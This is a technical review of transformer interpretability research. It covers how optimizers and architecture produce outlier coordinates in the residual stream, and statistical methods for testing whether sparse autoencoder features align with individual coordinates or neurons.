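Muon is a newer optimizer that treats the gradient of each weight matrix as a whole instead of scaling weights one by one. It decomposes the gradient as $G = U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal and $\Sigma$ contains only stretching factors, and uses approximately $UV^\top$ for the update. Rotating the gradient to $RG$ changes the update to $RUV^\top$, so the update rotates in the same way. Muon therefore has no preferred axes, and one might expect a model trained with it to have no outlier coordinates.

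Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* that switching from Adam to Muon is not enough to eliminate outliers. In 1.4-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, excess kurtosis was 1,819 with Adam and 1,575 with Muon. The Muon model still used Adam for its embeddings, which is common because it is faster, but even a model trained with Muon throughout had an excess kurtosis of 361.

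The outliers disappeared only when training combined Muon with two architectural changes: normalization with a single gain, and a learned matrix that mixes the coordinates of each embedding before it enters the stream. The excess kurtosis was then 0.04. The model averaged 41.4 on ten benchmarks, compared with 41.5 for the Adam model, so it did not need outlier coordinates to perform well. It also kept ordinary softmax and still had attention sinks. Attention sinks are therefore not sufficient to create outliers, even though OrthoAdam worked properly only when Kaul and colleagues removed the sinks.

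Park and colleagues then trained such a model, with 1.4 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens, and no outliers appeared. This is good evidence at that size, but it doesn't settle whether outliers would appear in much larger models trained with Muon, especially if their normalization has a separate gain for each coordinate.

Switching to Muon after a model has been trained with Adam does much less to reduce outliers. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compares the two optimizers in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. Muon gave lower activation kurtosis on four benchmarks, slightly higher on two and about the same on the other two. Chavan, Lele and colleagues (2026), in *S²D*, also found that large outliers remained after they applied Muon to an image model trained with Adam, although they measured activations in the MLP blocks, not the residual stream.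 This makes sense, because an optimizer that doesn't favor the axes also does nothing in particular to move an existing outlier off its axis.

### Fewer outliers with Adam

Adam alone is not a sufficient cause of extreme outliers, because changing the architecture while keeping Adam can greatly reduce them. He et al. removed the normalization layers from the main path of the transformer and compensated by scaling down each block's update and stabilizing the attention computation. They trained this model and an ordinary one, both with 7 billion parameters, using a version of Adam. Kurtosis averaged over 600 across layers in the ordinary model but peaked below 10 in the modified one, which predicted text just as well. They conclude that extreme outliers come from an interaction between normalization and optimizers that scale each weight's update separately.

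Qiu and colleagues kept both Adam and normalization. Their main experiments used 2-billion-parameter models trained on 120 billion tokens. With standard attention, the largest activation was about 6,000. Adding a learned gate to the attention output, which reduces attention sinks, lowered this to 2,800. They then tried two further changes:

- PreAffine multiplies each coordinate by a learned number before normalization. The largest activation fell to 640.
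- GatedNorm adds a small network after normalization that scales each coordinate by a number between 0 and 1, depending on the input. The largest activation fell to 430.

The loss fell slightly with each change, from 1.957 with the attention gate alone to 1.954 with PreAffine and 1.951 with GatedNorm. In the model with standard attention, capping the activations at 100 or lower made training diverge, and capping them at 1,000 raised the loss by 0.006.

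These results refute the claim that Adam inevitably produces large outliers, but they are consistent with the more plausible claim that Adam contributes to them in a standard transformer. Kaul and colleagues almost eliminated the outliers in one architecture by changing only the optimizer, while He and colleagues reduced them under Adam by changing the architecture. Both results would be expected if outliers need a combination of causes.

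### What the outlier coordinates do

Kaul and colleagues suspect that outlier coordinates are an artifact of the optimizer and do not correspond to anything meaningful in the text, because the same coordinates are large on every input. Qiu and colleagues agree that they carry little information about a particular text, but argue that the model uses them to control the size of the other coordinates.

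RMSNorm, the usual normalization in recent models, divides a vector by the square root of its average squared entry. For the vector with 1,279 ordinary entries and one of 20, the divisor is 1.15. If the outlier grows to 100, the divisor rises to 2.97, which shrinks every other coordinate by a factor of 2.6. The outlier is still about 34 after the division, but a small gain can suppress it. In a 24.6-billion-parameter model, Qiu and colleagues found that the gain for the outlier coordinate fell as low as 0.004, while most gains were close to 1. A gain that small would reduce the outlier in this example to 0.13. The next matrix would then receive scaled-down ordinary coordinates and almost nothing from the outlier.

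The gains are the most direct evidence for this account, since they would be hard to explain if the coordinate carried information for later layers. The success of GatedNorm is also consistent with it, because GatedNorm gives the model another way to scale its activations. Clipping is weaker evidence, since changing very large values could disrupt training for other reasons. Qiu and colleagues say they have not investigated why a model needs this rescaling.

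Rescaling does not explain why the outlier lies on a coordinate. RMSNorm's divisor depends only on the vector's length, which a large component in any direction increases. The gain on each coordinate can suppress an outlier there, but the next matrix can cancel a component in any other direction just as well. A model could therefore rescale its activations with a large component along a direction spread over all the coordinates, which neither the kurtosis nor the largest activation would clearly reveal.

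A calculation by He and colleagues helps to separate the two issues. Let the rows of a matrix $X$ be the vectors of $n$ tokens, scaled so that the average squared entry is 1. The matrix $X^\top X$ compares coordinates with one another, and $XX^\top$ compares tokens. The squared entries of these two matrices have the same sum, and the diagonal of $X^\top X$ determines He and colleagues' version of the kurtosis, so

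$$n^2 d\;\text{Kurt}(X) + \sum_{i\neq j}(X^\top X)_{ij}^2 = \sum_{a,b}(XX^\top)_{ab}^2.$$

The right-hand side is large when the tokens have similar vectors, for example because they all share one large component. In that case, either the kurtosis is high or many coordinates are strongly correlated. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained with Adam, the layer with the most extreme outliers had a kurtosis above 1,000 and also had the most similar token vectors, with an average correlation above 0.8.

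Rotating the stream leaves the similarity between tokens unchanged, because $XRR^\top X^\top = XX^\top$, but it typically lowers the kurtosis and raises the correlations between coordinates to compensate. He and colleagues report that the link between kurtosis and similarity depends on whether the optimizer scales each weight separately, as Adam does. This is consistent with an explanation in which the architecture and the data encourage a large shared direction, and Adam helps to align it with a coordinate. That explanation would answer both of Elhage and colleagues' original questions, although nobody has yet shown that it is the whole mechanism.

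### What "privileged" means

Researchers use "privileged" in at least three senses, and a coordinate can be privileged in one without being privileged in the others.

The rotation argument concerns the architectural sense. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) restates the argument as a formal proposition about idealized residual networks.

A basis is privileged in the statistical sense if values along its axes are distributed differently from values along random directions, which kurtosis measures. *QuaRot* can remove this kind of privilege from a trained model without changing its output, so the privilege describes how the model stores information, not what it computes.

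Shrinking outlier coordinates can make the basis more strongly privileged in the architectural sense. PreAffine and GatedNorm have both effects because they shrink outliers by acting on each coordinate separately, and a rotation cannot simply pass through either operation.

A direction is privileged in the functional sense if it has a special role in the model's computation, whether or not it is a coordinate. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* assigns a direction to each token in the vocabulary. The direction captures how a small change to the residual stream affects, on average, the model's tendency to produce that token now or later. The paper calls these directions "mechanistically privileged" because they interact with the model's weights more broadly than other directions. They outnumber the coordinates, and rotating the model would rotate them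 too without changing their roles.

Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, studies the direction that a model's final matrix associates with whichever token the model currently rates most likely. This direction changes as the model's prediction changes. In 18 models, Guda found that it was nearly at right angles to the directions along which the residual stream varied most. Disrupting the highest-variance directions closest to it changed the output at once, while disrupting the next group changed the output only several tokens later.

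Guda contrasts this direction with the privileged coordinates of earlier work, which researchers had described only as statistical anomalies. Under the rescaling account, outlier coordinates would also have a function, but one very different from representing a word or concept. An SAE feature that matched such a coordinate might carry information about the overall scale of the model's activations and little about the text.

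## Correlating features with coordinates

If a feature merely repeats coordinate 17, the two should rise and fall together from token to token. Researchers can check this by correlating the feature's activation with the coordinate's value over a large sample of text, without knowing what either one means. The test has five steps:

1. Run the model on a large, varied sample of text.
2. On every token, record each feature's activation and the value of every coordinate, at the layer whose vectors the SAE rebuilds.
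3. Compute Pearson's correlation coefficient, $r$, for each pair of a feature and a coordinate.
4. For each feature, keep the largest absolute value of $r$.
5. Compare it with a null, which is the largest value the same search would find if the coordinates had no special relation to the feature.

If feature $i$ has activation $f_{ti}$ on token $t$, and coordinate $k$ has the value $x_{tk}$, then

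$$r_{ik} = \frac{\sum_t (f_{ti}-\bar f_i)(x_{tk}-\bar x_k)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (f_{ti}-\bar f_i)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (x_{tk}-\bar x_k)^2}},$$

where the bars denote averages over tokens. A value of 1 means that the activation is an increasing straight-line function of the coordinate, −1 means a decreasing one, and 0 means no linear relationship. The fourth step ignores the sign because a feature could read a coordinate's negative direction.

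The test takes little compute. Marks and colleagues' dictionaries for Pythia-70M would give about 16.8 million values of $r$ per layer, which a computer can calculate from running totals. *Towards Universality* (2024) uses the same statistic to compare two models. It finds the largest $r$, over a million tokens, between each SAE feature of a Pythia model and any SAE feature of Mamba, a language model with a different architecture.

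### Anthropic's correlations

Bricken and colleagues applied the test to neurons before anyone at Anthropic reported applying it to coordinates. Their SAE decomposed the 512 hidden units of a one-layer transformer, and they examined four of the SAE's features in detail over about 40 million tokens. The table compares each feature with its best-matching neuron, its best-matching feature in a second transformer trained from a different random seed, and a simple rule for detecting the same kind of text.

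| Feature | $r$ with best neuron | $r$ with best feature in second model | $r$ with detection rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | not given | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| DNA sequences | not given | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Base64 (data encoded as text) | 0.18 | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| Hebrew | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.55 |

The numbers in the first two columns differ widely because the best-matching neurons also respond to other kinds of text. One neuron is the best match for both the Arabic and Hebrew features, and it responds to a mixture of non-English languages. The best match for the base64 feature also responds to code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses.

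The last column shows why a low $r$ can be misleading. The base64 feature correlates at only 0.38 with a rule for detecting base64, mostly because the rule also accepts hexadecimal strings, which have a feature of their own. For Hebrew, a companion feature covers some of the tokens the rule accepts.

Bricken and colleagues also tried picking the neuron with the largest weight in the feature's direction. They came to trust correlation more because, in rare cases, it revealed a similar neuron that they had not found using the weights. They suggest this may be because neurons have different scales.

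Templeton and colleagues correlated a random subset of features from their Claude 3 Sonnet SAE with about a million features against every neuron in the preceding layers. Those neurons write to the residual stream, so an SAE trained on the stream could have recovered them. For 82% of the features, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. The researchers also compared what a random set of features and their best-matching neurons responded to, and saw almost no resemblance.

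The paper's only sentence about coordinates reports no strong correlation, but it doesn't give the largest $r$, the number of features or tokens, or the value of $r$ that would count as strong. A May 2026 version repeats the sentence and adds no numbers. The 82% therefore describes neurons, and quoting it as a result about coordinates would be a mistake.

### Is 0.3 a low correlation?

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a correlation of 0.3 is very high. If two quantities are unrelated, their $r$ over $N$ independent tokens has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt N$, or 0.003 for 100,000 tokens. The largest of 240,000 such values would typically be about 0.015. When the post simulated the search with unrelated numbers, no correlation reached 0.02.

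The post estimates that Sonnet's preceding layers contain 240,000 neurons, based on 12,000 coordinates, 48 layers and 4 neurons per coordinate. Multiplying these gives 2.3 million, but the correction raises the typical maximum only to about 0.016, so the argument still holds.

Chance cannot explain a correlation of 0.3, but a feature and a neuron can correlate this strongly without being the same thing, because both respond to the same text. Suppose a neuron is active in $m$ equally common contexts that never overlap, and a feature is active in just one of them. If each context is rare, the feature and neuron have a correlation of about $1/\sqrt m$, which is 0.30 for 11 contexts. Bricken and colleagues' neuron for non-English languages behaves much like this. Shared content is therefore one candidate for the simple random process requested in the post, which would produce 0.3 without features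 depending heavily on individual neurons.

The remaining 18% of features have correlations above 0.3, though one commenter on the post asks whether so many really do. If the sample was representative, they amount to about 185,000 of the dictionary's live features. The published figures don't show whether these correlations are closer to 0.35 or 0.95, so we can't tell from them how many features are near-copies of neurons.

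### Interference can hide an exact match

A low $r$ is also weaker evidence against alignment than it looks, because a feature that lies exactly on a coordinate can still correlate weakly with it if that coordinate carries parts of many other features.

Suppose a residual stream with 1,000 coordinates holds 10,000 independent features in random directions, and each feature's activation has a variance of 1. The squared entries of a unit vector add up to 1, so each feature contributes a variance of about $1/1{,}000$ to each coordinate. Together, the features give every coordinate a variance of about 10.

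Now add one more feature with activation $a$, also with a variance of 1, and place it exactly on coordinate $k$. The variance of $x_k$ rises to 11. The covariance of $a$ and $x_k$ is 1, since the other features are independent of $a$. Therefore

$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1}\,\sqrt{11}} \approx 0.30.$$

This feature is maximally aligned, but someone who dismissed correlations of about 0.3 would call it distinct from every coordinate.

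A distributed feature has a typical entry of $1/\sqrt{1{,}000} \approx 0.032$, so its correlation with a typical coordinate is $0.032/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.01$. The largest of 1,000 random entries is about 3.4 times the typical size, so the feature's correlation with its best-matching coordinate is about 0.03. The test can still separate the two kinds of feature, but only with a threshold between 0.03 and 0.30, far below what most people would call a strong correlation.

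With $n$ features and $d$ coordinates, the aligned feature's correlation is $1/\sqrt{1+n/d}$. At 64 features per coordinate, the ratio in Marks and colleagues' dictionaries, this is 0.12. But real features have unequal variances. If the aligned feature had ten times the variance of each of the others, its correlation in the original example would be $\sqrt{10/20} \approx 0.71$.

### Thresholds can hide one too

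Most features are inactive on most tokens, but a coordinate has a positive or negative value on every token. This lowers $r$ even when a feature reads only one coordinate.

Let the coordinate $z$ follow a standard Gaussian, and let the feature's activation be $f = \max(z-\tau, 0)$. The feature is active only when the coordinate is more than $\tau$ standard deviations above its mean, and its activation then increases linearly with the coordinate. Let $\varphi(\tau)$ be the Gaussian density at $\tau$ and $Q(\tau)$ the probability that $z$ exceeds $\tau$.

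For a Gaussian variable, the covariance of $z$ with a function of $z$ equals the function's average slope. The slope of $f$ is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it, so the covariance is $Q(\tau)$. Integrating over the part of the Gaussian above $\tau$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[f] = \varphi(\tau)-\tau Q(\tau), \qquad \mathbb{E}[f^2] = (1+\tau^2)Q(\tau)-\tau\varphi(\tau).$$

The correlation is the covariance divided by the standard deviation of $f$, since $z$ has a standard deviation of 1:

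$$r(\tau) = \frac{Q(\tau)}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f^2]-\mathbb{E}[f]^2}}.$$

For $\tau=2$, this is $0.0228/0.0755 \approx 0.30$. For $\tau=3$, it is $0.00135/0.01426 \approx 0.09$.

| Threshold in standard deviations | Share of tokens with the feature active | $r$ with the coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.86 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.61 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.09 |

In every row, the feature is just the coordinate with a cut-off applied. The last row's frequency of 0.13% is not extreme, since Arabic script makes up the same share of tokens in Bricken and colleagues' data. The average live feature in Sonnet's million-feature SAE was active on less than 0.03% of tokens, because fewer than 300 features were active per token. A feature that rare would have a correlation of only about 0.05 with a Gaussian coordinate, even if the coordinate determined it completely.

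This makes Templeton and colleagues' sentence about coordinates weaker evidence than their result for neurons. Neurons have their own nonlinearity and their activations are often close to zero, so a neuron and a feature that detect the same thing can both be inactive on most tokens. A coordinate has no such nonlinearity, so we should expect a small $r$ for a rare feature whether or not it matches the coordinate.

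### A ceiling for each feature

One remedy is to divide the best coordinate's $r$ by the largest $r$ it could have reached. For this upper limit, a researcher can use the correlation between the feature's activation and the residual stream's projection onto the feature's encoder direction.

In the threshold example, the projection is the coordinate itself, so the ratio is 1 at every threshold. The ratio also works for the interference example. Projecting the stream onto any feature's direction includes about the same interference, so the ceiling is 0.30 for both aligned and distributed features. The best coordinate reaches the full ceiling for the aligned feature and about 11% of it for the distributed one.

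The ratio has a simple meaning if the residual stream is Gaussian. Let $p$ be the projection. One can split coordinate $k$ into a multiple of $p$ and a remainder independent of $p$. The activation depends only on $p$, so the remainder contributes nothing to the covariance, and

$$r(f, x_k) = r(f, p)\; r(p, x_k).$$

Dividing by the ceiling $r(f,p)$ therefore removes the effect of the threshold and leaves the correlation between the projection and the coordinate. If the residual stream also varies equally in all directions, this correlation equals the cosine similarity between the encoder direction and the coordinate axis.

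Real residual streams are not Gaussian, so another direction can occasionally correlate better with the activation than the projection does. The ceiling is therefore a benchmark rather than a strict upper limit. It also does not account for the decoder direction. A feature could write to a single coordinate but read from many, for example to cancel interference, and the correlation test would count it as distinct.

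### Matching the threshold and the sign

Another remedy is to threshold the coordinate as well. If the feature is active on 1% of tokens, one can keep only the highest 1% of the coordinate's values, subtract the cut-off from them and set the rest to zero. In the Gaussian example this reproduces the feature exactly, and $r$ rises from 0.30 or 0.09 to 1.

Thresholding can also remove much of the interference if features are sparse. Suppose each feature in the earlier example is active on 1% of tokens, always with the same strength. When the aligned feature is active, it raises its coordinate by about 10, while interference has a standard deviation of about 3.2. Replacing the coordinate's value with a yes-or-no signal that marks its highest 1% of values raises the aligned feature's correlation from 0.30 to about 0.67. The same change lowers the distributed feature's correlation with its best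 coordinate from 0.03 to about 0.01.

Researchers should treat the two signs of a coordinate separately, because one feature could activate when the coordinate is above 2 standard deviations and another when it is below −2. Thresholding the absolute value would combine these cases, and each feature would then have a correlation of only about 0.7 with a signal that should have matched it perfectly.

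*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) uses both ideas to compare features with neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski studied 13 open transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP block's output from its input. They counted each neuron as two units, one for each sign, and kept only the most active units on each token, typically 32 to 128. Even after this thresholding, features on one layer of Gemma 3 4B that closely matched a neuron were active about a third as often as the neuron. A feature can therefore have a stricter threshold than the unit it matches, as in the Gaussian example.

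They used the AUC instead of Pearson's $r$ to measure how well a neuron predicts whether a feature is active. The AUC is the probability that the neuron's value is higher on a random token where the feature is active than on a random token where it is not. It is 0.5 for an unrelated neuron and 1 for a perfect predictor. Every row of the table of thresholds above would have an AUC of 1, because the coordinate is always higher when the feature is active.

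The median AUC was 0.977 across 238 pairs of a feature and a neuron in Gemma 3 4B, chosen because their output directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. However, 29% of the pairs scored below 0.7. The encoder directions account for much of this variation. The median was at least 0.98 among pairs with an encoder similarity of 0.7 or more, but 0.61 among those between 0.3 and 0.5. A feature can therefore have nearly the same output direction as a neuron while being active on quite different tokens.

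A high AUC does not prove that a feature and a coordinate are identical either, particularly when the feature is rare. If a feature is active on one token in 1,000, an AUC of 0.977 means that about 23 inactive tokens in every 1,000 outrank a typical active one. Shabalin and Piotrowski also compare strengths using Spearman's correlation, which is Pearson's $r$ computed on ranks instead of values. They compute it only on tokens where the feature is active, because the many inactive tokens distort the estimate.

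Shabalin and Piotrowski's results also show why it matters whether features are counted equally or weighted by how often they activate. Two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, 8.9% of one transcoder's features were near-copies of neurons, but these produced 63.8% of all feature activations. The pattern was milder in an SAE they trained on MLP output coordinates, where matching features made up 4.4% of the dictionary and produced 19.2% of activations, under a looser cut-off. A random sample that counts every feature once, like the one behind the 82% for Sonnet, could therefore understate how much of a dictionary's activity comes from features that copy individual units.

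These are still neurons, and the study reports no correlations with residual-stream coordinates. But the same methods would work for coordinates, and open SAEs for the residual stream already exist.

### A null made of rotated coordinates

Shuffling the tokens gives only a weak null, because it tests whether a feature and a coordinate are related at all, and almost any two quantities in a language model are. It is more useful to test whether the coordinates match the feature better than other directions do. A researcher can do this by applying a random rotation to the recorded vectors and repeating the search. The rotated vectors come from the same tokens and contain the same information, but their axes are arbitrary.

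For the 1,000-coordinate stream, this null gives a best $r$ of about 0.03 for every feature. A distributed feature's best coordinate has an $r$ no higher than that. An aligned feature's coordinate has an $r$ of only 0.30, but this is still far above the null. The researcher should repeat the rotation many times and apply the same thresholds to the rotated coordinates. When many features are tested, some will exceed the null by chance. For example, if a researcher tests 1,000 distributed features against 100 rotations each, about 10 will correlate more strongly with a real coordinate than with any rotated one.

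It also helps to include a comparison that should succeed, such as one in a toy model, where researchers know the true features because they generate the data from them. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) reports each true feature's largest correlation with the model's own units and with the SAE's features. The SAE's features had higher correlations on average in every model. Both correlations approached zero for features that a toy model did not represent, so a low $r$ with the units can also mean that the model does not represent the feature.

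Rare features require large samples. A feature that is active once in 100,000 tokens is absent from 37% of samples of that size, and in many of the others its $r$ depends on a single token. In Bricken and colleagues' sample of about 40 million tokens, it would be active about 400 times. Oversampling text that activates the feature saves computation, but it changes $r$, which depends on how common the feature is in the sample. It does not change the AUC as long as the mix of tokens within the active and inactive groups stays the same.

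### Outlier coordinates can inflate the correlation

Outlier coordinates can produce a false match, whereas the problems discussed so far can hide a real one. This happens because a few extreme tokens can dominate both sums of squares in the formula for $r$.

Suppose the sample consists of passages of 128 tokens. On the first token of each passage, an outlier coordinate is 1,000 and a feature's activation is 50. On the other tokens, the two vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. (This example ignores the fact that activations cannot be negative.) The correlation is then 0.98, although the two are unrelated on 127 of the 128 tokens. It is 0 if the first tokens are excluded. Spearman's correlation would be about 0.02 even with the first tokens included, because it uses ranks, and an extreme value counts as just one high rank.

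Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that real SAEs are vulnerable to this. They trained SAEs on the middle layers of ten models and found that the first principal component, the direction in which the tokens' vectors vary most, accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. They attribute this large share to massive activations.

Most of these SAEs covered PC1 with 38 to 106 "tiles", features that each point partly along PC1 and partly elsewhere, rather than with a single aligned feature. On tokens with massive activations in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 active features had a cosine similarity of at least 0.1 with PC1. All of those features are active when the outlier coordinates are largest, so many could correlate strongly with the same coordinate, even though they cannot all be that coordinate and most point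 largely in other directions.

The tiles are also unstable. When Delisle and Tan retrained an SAE from a different random seed, at most 2.6% of the tiles had a close counterpart in the new dictionary, but the rare features that pointed mostly along PC1 returned every time. If a high correlation with an outlier coordinate came from a tile, retraining the SAE would probably produce a different feature with a similar correlation. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports that features aligned with the top principal components are generally hard to interpret, and that changing the SAE's size or sparsity does not remove them.

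Massive activations also make the rotated null less useful. If PC1 holds 97% of the variance and the rest is spread evenly over the other directions, a random direction typically has a correlation of about 0.97 with PC1. A feature that tracks PC1 will then correlate strongly with nearly all the rotated coordinates. The null correctly prevents a researcher from treating a high $r$ as proof of alignment, but it also makes a feature that does lie on an outlier coordinate look unremarkable.

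Leaving out the first token sometimes solves the problem. In Llama-3.1-8B, it lowers PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share remains at 99.7%. For Qwen, a researcher can subtract each vector's component along PC1 before computing the correlations, as Delisle and Tan did before they trained improved SAEs. The subtraction would also erase a real match with an outlier coordinate, so the researcher should report results with and without the subtraction.

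A commenter on the LessWrong post expects some of Sonnet's features to correlate strongly with outlier coordinates, unless Anthropic trains its models in a way that avoids outliers. Templeton and colleagues' report of no strong correlations could still be accurate for the features they sampled. Tiles made up only about 1% of the live features in Delisle and Tan's SAEs, so a random sample of 100 would miss all of them 37% of the time. But that share depends on the SAE's training. Adding a penalty on large activations, similar to the one in Sonnet's SAEs, raised the number of features partly aligned with PC1 in GPT-2 from 65 to 1,307. If Sonnet has massive activations, a random sample of its features could easily include such features.

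## Measuring how many coordinates a feature spans

The correlation between a feature and a coordinate depends on the sample of text, the feature's threshold and everything else the coordinate carries. Researchers can avoid these dependencies by looking at the SAE's weights instead. Each entry of a feature's unit vector is the feature's cosine similarity with the corresponding coordinate, so the test takes little enough compute to run on a whole dictionary and is well suited to finding a handful of aligned features among tens of thousands.

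### Four measures of concentration

Let $v$ be a feature's unit vector. Its squared entries add up to 1, so each one is that coordinate's share of the total. Four numbers describe how concentrated the vector is:

- The largest entry, $\max_k |v_k|$, is the cosine similarity with the closest coordinate, ignoring the sign.
- The top-1 share is the square of that entry.
- The top-10 share is the sum of the ten largest squares.
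- The participation ratio is $1/\sum_k v_k^4$.

The participation ratio measures the effective number of coordinates a vector spans. If a unit vector has $k$ nonzero coordinates of equal magnitude, each square is $1/k$, the fourth powers add up to $k \cdot 1/k^2 = 1/k$, and the ratio is $k$. The ratio is 2.5 for the distributed vector $(\tfrac23, \tfrac23, \tfrac13)$ and 1.04 for the aligned vector $(0.99, 0.1, 0.1)$.

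The entries of a random direction behave like Gaussian draws with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$. The fourth power of an entry averages $3/d^2$, so the sum of the fourth powers is about $3/d$ and the participation ratio, its reciprocal, is about $d/3$. In 4,096 dimensions, the ratio is about 1,365. A typical entry has magnitude $1/64 \approx 0.016$, and the largest in magnitude is about 3.8 times that, or 0.06.

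| Direction in 4,096 dimensions | Largest entry | Top-1 share | Top-10 share | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coordinate | 1 | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Four coordinates equally | 0.5 | 25% | 100% | 4 |
| Half the squared weight on one coordinate, the rest random | 0.71 | 50% | 51% | 4 |
| Random | 0.06 | 0.4% | 2.7% | 1,365 |
| All coordinates equally | 0.016 | 0.02% | 0.2% | 4,096 |

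A vector with a participation ratio of 4 can have only four nonzero coordinates, or all 4,096 can be nonzero. The top-10 share distinguishes these cases, so it makes sense to report several of these measures together.

The values for a random direction depend on $d$. In Pythia-70M, where $d = 512$, the largest entry is about 0.14 and the participation ratio about 171. The largest entry also depends on how many features a researcher searches. Across 32,768 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, it would be about 0.09. An entry of 0.3 in such a search is therefore far too large to be chance, even though it accounts for only 9% of the feature's squared weight.

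Uniformly random directions may be too easy a comparison, however. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, initialized some SAEs with random directions that had the same covariance as the model's activations. Such directions would also make a good null. Suppose 4,095 coordinates have a standard deviation of 1 and an outlier coordinate has one of 20. Half of the directions drawn this way have an entry above 0.2 in magnitude on the outlier, so a feature with a similar entry there may only reflect the activations' high variance along that axis.

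### Reading and writing

A feature's encoder and decoder directions can give opposite answers. Suppose a model with two coordinates represents feature A along $(1, 0)$ and feature B along $(0.6, 0.8)$. When A has strength $a$ and B has strength $b$, the residual stream is

$$x = (a + 0.6b,\; 0.8b).$$

The decoder needs the two original directions to rebuild $x$. The encoder has to undo their overlap to measure $a$ and $b$, which gives $a = x_1 - 0.75x_2$ and $b = 1.25x_2$. Feature A therefore reads two coordinates but writes to one, while feature B reads one but writes to two, so A is aligned only when judged by the decoder and B only when judged by the encoder.

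Neel Nanda makes the same distinction between a direction that represents a feature and one that detects it in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*. In an SAE that Nanda trained on the hidden units of a one-layer model, the median cosine similarity between a feature's encoder and decoder directions was only 0.5. This median excludes the roughly 60% of features that were active on fewer than one token in 10,000, whose encoder and decoder directions differed even more. Nearly all of those rare features had almost the same encoder direction, but their decoder directions varied widely.

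The decoder is a better guide than the encoder to how the model represents something, provided that the SAE has learned it correctly. The encoder determines which coordinates affect the feature's activation, but its entries can be misleading when coordinates differ in scale. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) gives the example of a coordinate that is about 1,000 on every input, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. An encoder weight of 0.01 on the large coordinate is smaller than a typical entry of a random unit vector in 4,096 dimensions, but it adds 10 to the feature's input, far more than the other coordinates contribute.

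In a newly initialized SAE, a feature with that weight is active on every input, and one with a weight of −0.01 is never active. A feature that never activates gets no gradient on its encoder weights, so it can stay dead. Outliers can therefore influence which features survive, which makes the surviving features' weights on those coordinates a biased sample. Simon and colleagues found that subtracting the average activation before training eliminated this cause of dead features in every model they tested. The problem was worst in models of proteins and images. They could train SAEs without dead features for all their language models.

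If the large coordinate is nearly constant, it carries little information, and the encoder's bias can cancel it. A researcher who wants to know which coordinates make a feature's input vary can multiply each encoder weight $w_k$ by that coordinate's standard deviation $\sigma_k$ before computing shares:

$$s_k = \frac{w_k^2\sigma_k^2}{\sum_j w_j^2\sigma_j^2}.$$

This is exact if the coordinates are uncorrelated. It gives an outlier coordinate a large share if its value varies a lot, but not merely because its average is large.

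### Most features are dense in neurons

Nanda's replication includes the best-known measurement of this kind, but it measures neurons rather than residual-stream coordinates. The SAE had 16,384 features for 2,048 hidden units. Leaving out the very rare features, Nanda sorted the rest by the squared entries of their decoder vectors:

- 92.1% were dense, with less than 35% of their squared weight on the top ten neurons.
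- 3.9% were "1-sparse", with more than 35% on one neuron and less than 10% on the next nine.
- 4.0% fell in between, and Nanda describes them as sparse in roughly ten neurons.

Nanda had expected many more features to be sparse in neurons, because few neurons are active on any one input and interpretable features seemed likely to involve few of them.

"Dense" covers a wide range here. The top-10 share of a random direction in 2,048 dimensions is about 5%, so a feature can have six times that share on its top ten neurons and still count as dense. A feature with a cosine of 0.5 with a single neuron could also count. Nanda measured kurtosis and found that the decoder entries of almost every feature had heavier tails than a Gaussian, which confirms that the features are not random directions. The most extreme feature had an excess kurtosis of about 1,700, which gives a participation ratio (approximately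 the number of dimensions divided by the kurtosis) of only 1.2.

Some of the density may come from the SAE rather than the model. Nanda could not rule out that the SAE learned noisy versions of features that are really much sparser, and reported a bug that left the decoder vectors with varying lengths. The matrix that follows the hidden units also reduces 2,048 numbers to 512, so three-quarters of the dimensions cannot affect the model's output. The SAE still has to reconstruct those dimensions, and Nanda found that a significant fraction of each feature's weights went to doing this.

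The result gives some reason to expect distributed features in the residual stream too. Hidden units have a nonlinearity that can make it useful for a feature to have its own unit, and even there only about 8% of features were concentrated on a few units. But hidden units are a poor guide to outlier coordinates, because those have a different origin. Nobody seems to have published the same breakdown for residual-stream coordinates, although it would be easy to compute with open SAEs.

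### Features that read outlier coordinates

The published evidence about coordinates comes mostly from individual cases. Cunningham and colleagues studied a feature that detects apostrophes and looked for the coordinate that best represents apostrophes. They found the coordinates with the most extreme values on the apostrophe in a sentence containing "don't" and "It is now up to Dave". Three of the top four candidates were outlier coordinates. The fourth, coordinate 21, often had extreme values on apostrophes.

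Coordinate 21 ranked only tenth among the coordinates that the apostrophe feature reads, and none of the nine above it had apostrophes among its top activations. If the ranking is by weight, the feature's cosine with coordinate 21 is at most 0.32, because its squared cosines with all the coordinates add up to 1 and the tenth-largest cannot exceed 0.1. In that case, the feature is clearly not coordinate 21. It could lie close to one of the other nine, but then it would be hard to explain why the feature detects apostrophes so much better than that coordinate does.

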